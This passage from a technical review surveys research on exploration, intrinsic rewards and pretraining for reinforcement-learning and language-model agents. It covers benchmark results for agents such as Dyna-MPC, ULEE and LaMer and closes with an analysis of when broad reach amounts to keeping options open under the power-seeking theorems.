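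The planner, Dyna-MPC, adds another 6 points. Before each action, the agent samples about 500 sequences of five actions, some from its policy, and predicts the outcome of each with the world model. The critic estimates the reward that would follow the fifth action. The agent keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this 12 times. The last 5 points come from replacing disagreement with a reward for observations that greatly change the world model's estimate of the current state.

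The final agent's scores varied by task, from 121% on the walker's flip, where it beat a DreamerV2 agent trained on that task for 2 million steps, to only 71% on running with four legs. Whether this approach is faster than training from scratch depends on how many tasks share the pretraining. For a single task, the agent takes 2.1 million steps in total, slightly more than the 2 million needed from scratch. For all four tasks on one robot, it takes 2.4 million instead of 8 million.

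With a world model, longer pretraining usually improved scores up to about 4 million steps, and only two combinations of method and robot got slightly worse after that. But the pretrained model was incomplete. When Rajeswar and colleagues let the agent learn the reward in advance and plan without any fine-tuning, it did poorly. Fine-tuning helped most on the tasks where it changed the model's predictions most. Some of the 100,000 fine-tuning steps therefore went into learning about the robot, which pretraining was meant to do.

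URLB also makes the problem easier by keeping the environment almost identical in both phases. Rajeswar and colleagues tested their agent on walking robots with different leg lengths, delayed actions and added noise, and found that pretraining still helped. With mild or moderate changes to the four-legged robot, the pretrained agent did better after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning than an agent trained from scratch for a million steps.

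### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one agent

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, testing 24 intrinsic rewards in the successor agent, DreamerV3. In their setup, an intrinsic reward can affect the world model only through the data the agent collects. Before the agent adapts to a task, they replace its policy and critic with untrained ones, so any benefit comes from the model and the stored data rather than from a policy that already moves well.

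Pretraining helped most in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and combines them into tools. After 5 million steps of pretraining and 500,000 with reward, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent without pretraining. The agent without pretraining would need about 3.11 million steps with reward to match that score, or 6.22 times as many. However, the pretrained agent took 5.5 million steps in total, so pretraining would reduce the total number of steps only if a second task of similar difficulty also used it.

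That agent used a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies RND's novelty by a measure of how much a state differs from earlier ones in the same episode. Rewards based on prediction did best as a group. Methods based on skills or empowerment did poorly with camera images, and in Craftax many of them did no better than random actions. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information becomes too difficult to estimate with such complex observations.

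However, individual methods can differ widely from their family's average. ProtoRL and APT both reward entropy, but over nine settings ProtoRL improved results by 25.8% on average, slightly more than Never Give Up's 23.8%, while a version of APT reduced them by 1.7%. A plain prediction-error reward improved results by 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for ICM, so ICM's special encoder was unnecessary once the agent had a good world model.

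The experiment also puts skill methods at a disadvantage because it discards the pretrained policy, and the skills with it. A skill method can then help only by collecting good data. Keller and colleagues suggest giving the world model the skill code as an input so that an agent could plan with its skills.

More training inside the world model can make an agent worse at adapting to the real task. In experiments that varied how long the new policy trained in the model before starting the real task, more training always helped on the walker. In Craftax, however, the agent adapted worse after 500,000 updates than after 5,000. A policy can become very good at the parts of the game that the model predicts well and then be slow to leave them.

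### When skill methods do better

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite ranking. After 4 million steps of pretraining, skill methods generally did better than curiosity methods across 13 tasks in four environments.

DUSDi divides the skill code into parts and rewards each part for affecting its own aspect of the environment, with a small penalty for affecting the others. With an ordinary skill code, by contrast, changing the code might alter a car's speed, steering and headlights all at once, so it would be hard to switch on the lights without leaving the road.

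DUSDi did about as well as earlier methods on the two-legged walker and much better in the other environments, which require an agent to control several things at once. In one, a single controller moves ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In another, a household robot has to drive around a room, aim its camera and point a remote control at appliances.

Much of the disagreement with URLB comes from how the agents use their skills. In URLB, the agent picks one skill and changes its weights. Hu and colleagues freeze the skills and train a second policy to choose a new skill code at regular intervals, so it matters that each code reliably produces its own behaviour. CIC, which beat the other skill methods on URLB, did very badly in this setup. Its reward depends only on the variety of states, so the effect of a code is hard for the second policy to predict.

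The results also depend on the tasks. Most of the walker's tasks mainly require moving its body from place to place, and controlling several things separately helps little with that. Hu and colleagues chose the other environments because separate control is useful there, and they gave DUSDi a list of the things to control. Their curiosity agents also had no second policy and just fine-tuned the first. Some of the skill methods' lead may therefore come from making fewer, longer-lasting decisions, which a curiosity agent could also do if it had suitable low-level behaviours.

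### Practising on self-set goals

In all these experiments, the agent learns a new task by changing its weights. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) instead trains an agent to adapt without changing them. In its method, ULEE, the agent plays a series of episodes with the same hidden goal and keeps a memory of its observations, actions and rewards so far. The agent has to find the goal in the early episodes and go straight to it in the later ones.

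During pretraining, the agent practises on goals that the system sets for itself. A second policy explores each environment and receives more reward for reaching goals that are difficult for the agent. A separate network predicts that difficulty, and the agent practises on goals with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.

ULEE measures failure only over the last episodes of a series. If the agent misses a goal in its first ten episodes and then reaches it every time, ULEE counts that goal as easy, because the agent already knows how to find it. A system that measured only the first attempt would count the goal as hard and keep practising it. In Pappalardo's experiments, measuring performance after adaptation helped more as the tasks got harder.

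The tests used grid worlds with four or six rooms, where the agent sees only the 25 squares nearest to it. Objects change when they meet, according to rules that differ between tasks. In the harder tasks, the agent may have to trigger one or two of these rules before it can achieve the goal.

Within 20 episodes on new tasks, ULEE's agent reached more than twice as many goals as agents that used DIAYN or acted at random. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose by a factor of up to three. But on two of the three benchmarks, it received no reward on 60% of the tasks. Its results kept improving as pretraining increased to 5 billion steps, 2,500 times URLB's limit, whereas DIAYN's soon levelled off or got worse.

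The goals an agent practised affected which tasks it was ready for. Pappalardo tested agents trained on two kinds of goal in unfamiliar grid layouts. One kind specified how many of each object the grid should contain, and the other specified the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. When the task was to unlock a door, agents trained on object counts had an average return of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for those trained on exact arrangements. When the task was to cross a large empty room, agents trained on exact arrangements did better, averaging 0.53 against 0.23, though results varied widely between training runs.

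### Studying an environment before the tasks arrive

Language-model agents can prepare for unknown tasks without an intrinsic reward. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (September 2026), Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, time to study an environment before anyone set a task. It could explore the files and tools and write material for later use, such as an index, a script or a guide. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then attempted the tasks with that material available. Neither model's weights changed during the process.

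The researchers compared two fixed procedures, Preping and Corpus2Skill, with two versions of this free study. Preping invents practice tasks, attempts them and records the lessons. Corpus2Skill sorts documents into a hierarchy of topics. In the second version of free study, the model also had an archive of ready-made methods, including both fixed procedures. Each score below is an average over three separate rounds of study, with three attempts at every task after each round.

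| Benchmark | No study | Preping | Corpus2Skill | Free study | Free study with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on 100,195 documents (BCP-G) | 0.197 | 0.285 | 0.471 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| Office documents (OfficeQA) | 0.549 | 0.609 | 0.535 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| A fictional law firm (Harvey LAB) | 0.260 | 0.299 | 0.227 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Data analysis (DABStep) | 0.353 | 0.464 | 0.324 | 0.400 | 0.529 |
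| Professional work in 31 settings (APEX-Agents) | 0.183 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.603 | 0.688 | 0.665 |

Studying improved the score in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Corpus2Skill. An agent without notes needed two to eight attempts per task, even with only its best attempt counted, to beat the single-attempt score of the best agent that had studied. Those extra attempts cost 1.6 to 5.5 times as much as the single attempt with notes. These figures exclude the cost of studying, so the notes save money only if agents use them on enough tasks.

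Samuel and colleagues tried study budgets from \$1 to \$50 on three benchmarks and found that spending more rarely helped. Scores rose steadily only on the law firm benchmark, and only for free study, from 0.271 to 0.348 without the archive and from 0.249 to 0.332 with it. The researchers suspect that current models are poor at planning around a budget and use a larger one to do more of the same.

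Looking at more of the environment did not reliably help either. Corpus2Skill processed all 697 office files but scored lower than the no-study baseline. At the law firm, finding the firm's special tool for reading documents seems to have mattered more than breadth. Both versions of free study found the tool and did better than the methods that never used it.

Some notes were harmful. In one professional task, an incomplete guide led the weaker model to general pricing documents instead of the two files with the figures it needed. Even with the archive, the studying model could choose poorly. On the largest document collection, it left out Corpus2Skill, although that method alone would have scored far higher. The two models belong to the same family, so the notes might be less useful to a model from another family.

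### Why pretrained agents adapt faster

Pretraining may speed up adaptation by improving perception. URLB supports this explanation, because pretraining had a clearer advantage with camera images than with joint readings, which already contain the information the agent needs. An agent that has learned to interpret images can learn a task faster even if it has learned nothing about how to act.

The evidence for a learned world model is stronger. In Rajeswar and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised scores by more than twice as many points when the agent had a world model. A world model includes an image encoder, so better perception could explain part of that gain. But Keller and colleagues also tested agents on 25 tasks using joint readings rather than images. Each agent learned the task's reward from its exploration data and trained its policy entirely on experience simulated by its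 world model. Many matched agents trained directly on the task, so knowing how the body moves is valuable even when perception is easy.

A simpler explanation for success with walking robots is that pretraining teaches basic motor control. Standing, walking and running all require staying upright, so any pretraining that teaches balance helps with all three. The hopping robot in the skill-discovery section did better after pretraining with a constant reward for not falling than after learning skills. A robot could therefore adapt quickly without having learned to reach many different places.

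The effect of wide data is easier to test, because researchers can keep the agent the same and change only how it explores. Keller and colleagues did this in Craftax and found that the choice of intrinsic reward made a large difference. But for URLB's robot arm, Rajeswar and colleagues found that data from random actions or skill methods was more useful than data from the curiosity and entropy rewards, so more adventurous exploration isn't always better.

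To isolate the effect of reach, an experiment should keep the encoder, model and data fixed and change only the policy that begins the new task. Rajeswar and colleagues came closest when they gave the same world model either the exploratory policy or an untrained one. The exploratory policy helped the two-legged robot slightly and the four-legged robot a great deal, but these robots also benefit from balance, which an untrained policy lacks. The robot arm is a better test of reach because it cannot fall over, and it did worse with the exploratory policy than with the untrained one.

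Pratticò and colleagues found the opposite in small grid-world mazes, where ROVER's wide-ranging policy was a better starting point than other methods' policies when only the goal gave a reward. Exploring widely helps an agent find a reward only if the reward is somewhere it would not otherwise go. They designed the mazes with bottlenecks and hard-to-reach places, so an agent that stayed near the start would rarely find anything. The arm's targets, by contrast, were usually closer to its starting position than the places its exploratory policy went.

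ULEE measures reach most directly, by counting the goals an agent achieves on new tasks. But its agent and the DIAYN agent have different training goals and use memory differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much reach contributes to later learning.

### No score for keeping options open

URLB and Craftax measure reward, Pappalardo measures reward and goals reached, and Samuel and colleagues measure how well an agent completes its tasks. None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent prefers states that leave more outcomes possible, so an agent could score highly on any of them without that preference.

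Resets make such a preference less useful. A URLB robot that ends up in an awkward position loses at most the rest of the episode. ULEE's harder tasks include rules that lead to dead ends, so an agent that avoided these would earn more within an episode. But the environment resets before the next episode, so trying a bad rule once does little harm. The total score also depends on memory, navigation and luck, so it doesn't measure any such caution separately.

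The language-model experiment protects the environment in another way, by having the agent study an isolated copy of the system, where it may add files but must leave the originals in place. Because of these restrictions, the experiment can't show whether the agent would have been careful without them. Samuel and colleagues warn that an agent studying a real system could take costly or irreversible actions, and recommend limited permissions and human approval.

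The choice of tasks is also an obstacle, because most of these tasks reward one particular outcome from the start, so the agent has little reason to wait before committing. A test of option-keeping would require the agent to make an irreversible choice before it could know which outcome will be rewarded, as in the version of the fork where the agent learns the rewarded state only after its first move.

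## Whether training on task reward alone produces exploration

Most of the methods described so far reward the agent directly for reaching or learning about many states, so they cannot show whether exploration would arise without that reward. Song and colleagues found a link between effective empowerment and task success, but this does not settle the question either, because they compared finished models and did not train any. Better evidence comes from experiments that train agents only on task reward and then measure how they gather information. Two such experiments, published nine months apart, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

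### Language-model agents that stop looking

The evidence against the idea that training on task reward alone produces exploration comes from *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026). It used three text environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, a house and yard with scientific instruments; and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes. Each agent had up to 100 steps and no task, only an instruction to learn as much as possible about its surroundings.

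The researchers scored each agent by its checkpoint coverage. For every environment, a program lists $M$ checkpoints $c_1,\dots,c_M$: the places an agent can visit, the important objects, and the actions that work on them. Coverage is the share that the agent discovers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\,c_i \text{ discovered}\,].$$

For example, the agent has to open a drawer to get credit for the fact that the drawer opens. The program checks this by matching the environment's text, so no other model has to judge the result.

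The researchers then trained two small models on ordinary tasks with GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the above-average attempts more likely. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1, regardless of what else the agent had learned about its surroundings. The table shows coverage in percent. The last column shows how each agent's notes changed the success rate of a separate, untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, in percentage points.

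| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average | Effect of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Task training reduced coverage in all six comparisons. Much of the drop for Qwen2.5-7B came from stopping early, after an average of 7 to 12 steps compared with 37 to 63 before training. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once, declared itself done, and then wrote that it needed to explore the environment to learn more. Early stopping does not explain every result, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps as the original and still covered slightly less.

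Adding an exploration reward reversed the effect. Mixed training included one exploration attempt, rewarded by coverage, for every five task attempts. In ALFWorld, the resulting agents covered more than task-trained agents at every step budget and also did better at the tasks. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 23.4% before training, 73.9% after task training and 77.2% after mixed training. When the agents could explore before receiving the task, the mixed agent's rate rose to 79.5%, while the task-trained agent's fell to 73.5%. Training on the exploration reward alone roughly doubled the original success rate, to 48.7%, which supports the case for reward-free pretraining.

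The coverage test may not reveal the agent's habits. Task training always gave the agent a goal, so having none was unfamiliar, and it may have stopped simply because it had nothing to complete. But the agents also differed in failed attempts at ordinary tasks, where they did have a goal. There, 63.4% of the task-trained agent's actions were repeats, compared with 24.9% for the mixed agent. The task-trained agent sought information in 1.0% of its actions, compared with 7.5% for the mixed agent. It never recovered from an error, while the mixed agent did so 20.1% of the time. Task-trained agents also did much worse in altered versions of ALFWorld, where objects had moved or normally open containers started closed.

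Claude Opus 4.5's results are the strongest counter-evidence in the same table. The model covered almost everything, and its notes helped the weaker model in all three environments. But the researchers could not inspect its training, so it might have learned to explore from task rewards in many environments, from explicit exploration rewards or from human writing about investigation. The prompt also told every agent to explore systematically, so high coverage shows only that a model can explore when asked.

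How much task reward narrows the Qwen models' behaviour may also depend on their earlier training. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, gave two copies of Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Beforehand, one copy had learned to predict only the commands in recorded sessions, while the other had also learned to predict the computer's responses. After reinforcement learning, the second copy tried a wider range of commands. With 16 attempts per task, it solved 24 of 89 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the first copy, although its average success per attempt was slightly lower.

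*Look Before You Leap* gives good evidence that one common way of training small language models on tasks can make them worse at exploring their surroundings. It covers two trained models, three text environments and one kind of exploration, and leaves open whether arranging the same task reward differently would have the opposite effect.

### Agents that learn to explore by maximising reward

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect in networks with memory. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. The network can then learn a new task of the same kind without changing its weights, because its internal activity keeps track of what has happened so far. Learning a new task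 well includes finding out what it rewards, so this training could produce exploration without a bonus for exploring.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) expected training on task reward alone to produce exploration under three conditions. The environment must repeat, so that what the agent learns early remains useful. The agent must remember what it learned. Training must also credit an early action for the later rewards it makes possible. They then removed each condition in turn.

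Their agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest predicted value and never received an exploration bonus. In the first environment, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown odds. After each episode, the odds changed with probability $1/n$, so they lasted $n$ episodes on average. The second environment was Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes. Its layout changed between episodes with the same probability, and the agent earned a larger reward for reaching the goal quickly.

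Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best choice gets 1. With $n = 30$ and a memory of 1,024 tokens, the agent scored 0.70 on the slot machines. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that draws a plausible set of odds from its current beliefs and plays the machine that looks best under them, scored 0.61. A simpler method that usually plays the best-looking machine and occasionally a random one scored 0.50.

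| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average episodes before a change** | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 | |
| Slot machines | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.04 | |
| Frozen Lake | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.05 | |
| **Memory in tokens** | 1,024 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Slot machines | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 | – |

Scores fell to about the random level when the environment changed after every episode or the memory was too short. Frozen Lake needed a longer memory because its episodes take more steps.

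These scores measure exploration only indirectly. If the odds change after every episode, what the agent learns about the machines can't help it, so even an agent that explored constantly would score about zero. A short memory prevents the agent from using information as well as from seeking it. The agent's movements in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. On one grid, it tried several routes in the early episodes and later mostly took the ones that led to the goal. In some runs, however, it found the goal by chance and stopped exploring, and in others it kept walking into walls and never found the goal.

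The third condition was only partly necessary. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to maximize reward only within the current episode, its score on the slot machines hardly changed, but its score in Frozen Lake fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest that the language model's value predictions vary with the details of its memory, almost as if they were random samples from a distribution of plausible values. Choosing the action with the highest prediction would then resemble Thompson sampling. The agent's choices started out varied and became more consistent with experience, which fits this explanation but does not establish the mechanism.

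Random actions also supplied all the training data and filled the agent's memory before each test. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn an exploratory policy from task rewards when it is given varied data, but not that it would have collected such data itself.

### Why earlier researchers added something extra

Researchers had previously found that task reward produced too little exploration on harder problems. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) argue that agents with memory tend to behave too predictably. Adding random noise to each action doesn't help much, because the agent in effect switches plans at every step. Their method, MAESN, draws one random code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Training shapes how the codes affect behavior, so the agent sticks to one sensible attempt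 at a time. MAESN still trains on task reward, but its designers built in the source of variety.

With sparse rewards, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, went further and trained a separate exploration policy with its own intrinsic reward. One network predicts the next state and reward from the agent's experience so far, and another also knows which task the agent is in. The exploration policy earns the difference between their errors:

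$$r_{\text{int}} = \text{error without the task's identity} - \text{error with it}.$$

The difference between the two networks' prediction errors is large where an observation would help identify the task. Both networks predict pure noise equally badly, so it earns almost no reward. *MetaCURE* calls this "empowerment-driven" exploration, but the difference measures information about the task rather than the influence of actions on later states.

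DeepMind's XLand agents show a similar mixture. XLand is a vast family of simulated 3D games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on a constantly changing selection of these games. Each agent is told its goal, such as putting a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, but must judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like deliberate investigation. In one test, an agent had to place three cubes so that the purple one was close to both the black and the yellow, but those two were not close to each other. It repeatedly rearranged the cubes and looked at the result, and found a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds. In another test, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, which could never happen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then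 froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers suggest that trying things out may be a general fallback when the agent does not know what to do. However, these are selected cases, and throwing objects at random would also sometimes produce a ramp.

Ordinary task reward was not enough to train these agents, however. The first two of five generations used "self reward-play", which pays the agent whenever it changes whether its goal is satisfied:

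$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|.$$

In self reward-play, the agent has to achieve a goal, undo it, and then achieve it again. DeepMind introduced this because ordinary reward discouraged agents from touching things, since an agent already earning reward may lose it by moving an object. Only the last three generations trained on ordinary reward, and each began by imitating the best agent of the generation before. When the researchers removed self reward-play and the automatic selection of suitable tasks from the early stage, the agents learned nothing useful. The later agents may therefore experiment partly because earlier agents were trained with an explicit exploration objective.

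### Exploring towards one hard goal

An agent can also explore while pursuing a single task. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of a desired result, such as a block in the left-hand bin. The robot received no reward, even for success, and had no easier goals to practise on. Its objective was to maximise the probability of reaching the goal state, which is equivalent to earning a reward of 1 there when the environment has finitely many states.

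Random behaviour never solved any of the three robot tasks in 600,000 episodes per task. The trained robot first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving the block and 15,895 at inserting a peg. Long before it succeeded, it learned to move its hand, then push objects, then pick them up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it visited new positions less often.

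Other algorithms rarely reached the same goals, even with a reward of 1 near the goal or a detailed reward for progress, so the learning algorithm must explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' method represents each state as a list of numbers, and trains the list for each state and action to match the lists for the states that tend to follow. When Liu and colleagues replaced this structure with an ordinary value network, exploration became much less effective.

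Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out why. They show that, under a simplifying assumption about the trained representations, the policy maximises an implicit reward for visiting states that resemble the goal:

$$r(s) = \psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g),$$

where $\psi(s)$ is the representation of a state and $\psi(g)$ that of the goal. At first, all states look much like the goal. As the agent visits a region without finding the goal, training makes the representations of the region's states less like the goal's, so the agent goes elsewhere. When it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more like it, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

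Interventions support this account. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave one patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour through it, even on its way to the real goal. The effect also appeared without a neural network, when they stored each state's representation as a list of numbers in a table. But when the table held a single similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

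The implicit reward works much like a novelty bonus, although nobody added one. The exploration comes from the learning process and fades when the agent succeeds, so the trained policy won't necessarily investigate new environments. The exploration also depends on the goal. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed for it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unvisited.

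Intrinsic rewards remain competitive for problems where rewards are rare. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, report the best results so far on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Their agent learns its skills from an intrinsic reward, because a method that builds skills from task reward can't begin until the agent receives its first reward.

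### When gathering information pays

The conflict between the two main studies largely disappears once we consider whether information gathered now can increase a reward that training counts. Suppose the agent in the fork example knows that L always gives 0.4. The same one of A, B and C gives 1 in every episode, but the agent does not know which. Trying one of these three doors at random gives 1/3 on average, so an agent that maximises reward in a single episode goes to L.

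Now give it a second episode, with rewards there multiplied by $\gamma$. Going to L twice is worth $0.4 + 0.4\gamma$. If the agent tries a door first, it finds the reward a third of the time and can return to it. Otherwise it has an even chance with the two remaining doors. Trying a door is therefore worth

$$\frac{1}{3} + \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\Big) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\gamma,$$

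which is more than L offers whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/4. If the agent forgets what it found, or the rewarded door changes between episodes, L is better for every value of $\gamma$.

The same example suggests why an agent can sometimes explore without looking ahead. If L gave no reward, even an agent that cared only about the current episode would try a door, and after a failure it would try a different one. It would explore as a by-product of seeking immediate reward. Looking ahead matters when the agent has to give up immediate reward to learn more.

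Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested this idea on Qwen3-4B, one of the models whose coverage fell in *Look Before You Leap*. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection that it can read during the next attempt. Training credits an action in the first attempt with

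$$G = g_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\,g_2 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,g_3,$$

where $g_1$ is the reward from that action onwards in the first attempt, and $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the returns of the next two. At the usual setting of 0.6, a success in the second attempt adds 0.6 to the credit for what the agent did in the first. All of this is task reward.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary training method, which used the same number of attempts per update but credited each one separately. It shows the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts.

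| Environment | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, a shopping site | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if it spent some of the first attempt gathering information. But part of the gain may come from learning to use reflections, which training also rewarded. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent's action sequences varied most before training. Ordinary training sharply reduced this variety, while LaMer's longer credit preserved more of it.

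The best weight for later attempts depended on the task. A setting of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while a higher setting of 0.9 helped in MineSweeper, where much of the board is hidden. The extra practice at adapting also helped with unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, LaMer solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type absent from its training, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

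These results explain much of what happened in *Look Before You Leap*. Its task-trained agents knew their task from the start and were rewarded for each attempt separately. Searching for a mug could earn reward if the task required one, but opening drawers unrelated to that search could not. Such an agent should learn to look for what its training tasks require and ignore everything else. The explanation is incomplete because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much of an environment their agents would cover without a task. Training the same model both ways and giving both versions the coverage test would be more conclusive.

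### Exploring can use up options

Even if task reward does produce exploration, the agent may make some outcomes unreachable by trying an action to find out what it does. In MineSweeper, clicking on a mine reveals where it is but loses the game. LaMer's agent can still use that information because its next attempt starts on the same board. In the Frozen Lake grid described earlier, the agent learned to avoid holes partly by falling into them. Holes accounted for about 9% of its time steps in the first three episodes and only 0.2% from the eighth onwards.

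The same reward can lead an agent to make the opposite choice if it has only one episode. In the two-episode fork, the agent tries a door because it can use the result after the reset. Without a second episode, it takes the certain 0.4 in L, where it learns nothing and has no options left. How much an agent explores is a separate question from how it should treat its options when it knows its task and when it doesn't.

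The coverage measure does not distinguish careful from careless exploration. In ScienceWorld, an agent gets credit for discovering how to mix substances, even if it cannot separate them again. The exploration prompt includes an instruction to note which actions are reversible, but the coverage reward doesn't penalise irreversible ones. An agent could therefore achieve full coverage but change its surroundings so that many tasks are no longer possible.

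XLand's self reward-play doesn't reward agents for keeping their successes reversible, even though they have to undo each success to earn the next reward. The training sets the discount factor to zero each time an agent earns this reward, so the actions leading to one success get no credit for what follows. An agent that achieves its goal irreversibly loses future rewards, but the training signal doesn't connect that loss to the action that caused it. Ordinary reward in XLand instead made agents reluctant to disturb anything. That reluctance can preserve options, but the agents learned less about what they could do with them.

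## Whether broad reach amounts to keeping options open

The strongest argument linking this literature to keeping options open starts from the claim that, averaged over many possible rewards, an agent does better from a state with wide reach than from one with narrow reach. Training on many tasks also averages over rewards, so it should teach an agent to favour states with wide reach, even without a bonus for reach.

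The first step holds in the fork example. An agent at R that knows where the reward is succeeds in three of the four tasks, while an agent in L succeeds in only one. Whether the second step holds depends on when the agent finds out which task it has.

### When the agent learns its task

A task-conditioned policy is given the task before it moves. It goes right when the reward is in A, B or C and left when the reward is in L, so it earns 1 in every episode without any preference for R. Adding such a preference would change nothing when the reward is in A, B or C. If it were strong enough to make the policy go right when the reward is in L, the average reward would fall to 3/4.

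An agent that learns the task only after its first move earns 3/4 on average by going right and 1/4 by going left. It should therefore learn to go right during training, even if that move reduces its reward by up to half a unit.

The two cases involve different averages. Let $V^*_r(s')$ be the most the agent can earn from state $s'$, which is either L or R, when the reward function is $r$. The best possible average reward is

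$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{s'} V^*_r(s')\Big] \quad\text{or}\quad \max_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[V^*_r(s')\big],$$

where the first expression applies if the agent learns the task before moving and the second if it learns the task afterwards. Only in the second case does the agent gain by comparing L and R by their average value. In the first, it compares them separately for each task, and the averaging comes after it has chosen.

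Going right is worth less if the agent never learns the task, because it has to guess which door to take. The table shows the average reward for each first move when the remaining tasks are equally common.

| Share of tasks with the reward in L | Learns task after moving: left | Learns task after moving: right | Never learns task: left | Never learns task: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
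| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Keeping options open is useful only if the agent will later learn something that helps it choose between them. Even then, going left is better if the reward is in L more than half the time. So training on many tasks can teach an agent to go right, to go left or to do whatever the current task requires.

Much multitask training belongs to the first case. For example, XLand's agents and the task-trained language models in *Look Before You Leap* were given their tasks before they acted.

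### What the power-seeking theorems count

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average of what an optimal agent could earn from there, over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $r(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

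To apply this to the fork, suppose an episode runs forever and each state has a fixed reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in L gets the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. An agent at R can settle in the best of three states, and the largest of three such draws averages 3/4. The power is therefore 1/2 at L and 3/4 at R.

Their main argument does not depend on that distribution. Suppose the rewards in L, A, B and C are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the end state counts. Going left is optimal, but swapping L's reward with that of A, B or C makes going right optimal. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four states, going left is optimal in the six that put the 4 in L, and going right is optimal in the other 18.

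Turner and colleagues prove that a similar comparison holds whenever the possibilities after one action contain a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another. By "most reward functions" they mean at least half of the rearrangements of any given reward function, and in the fork the share is three in four.

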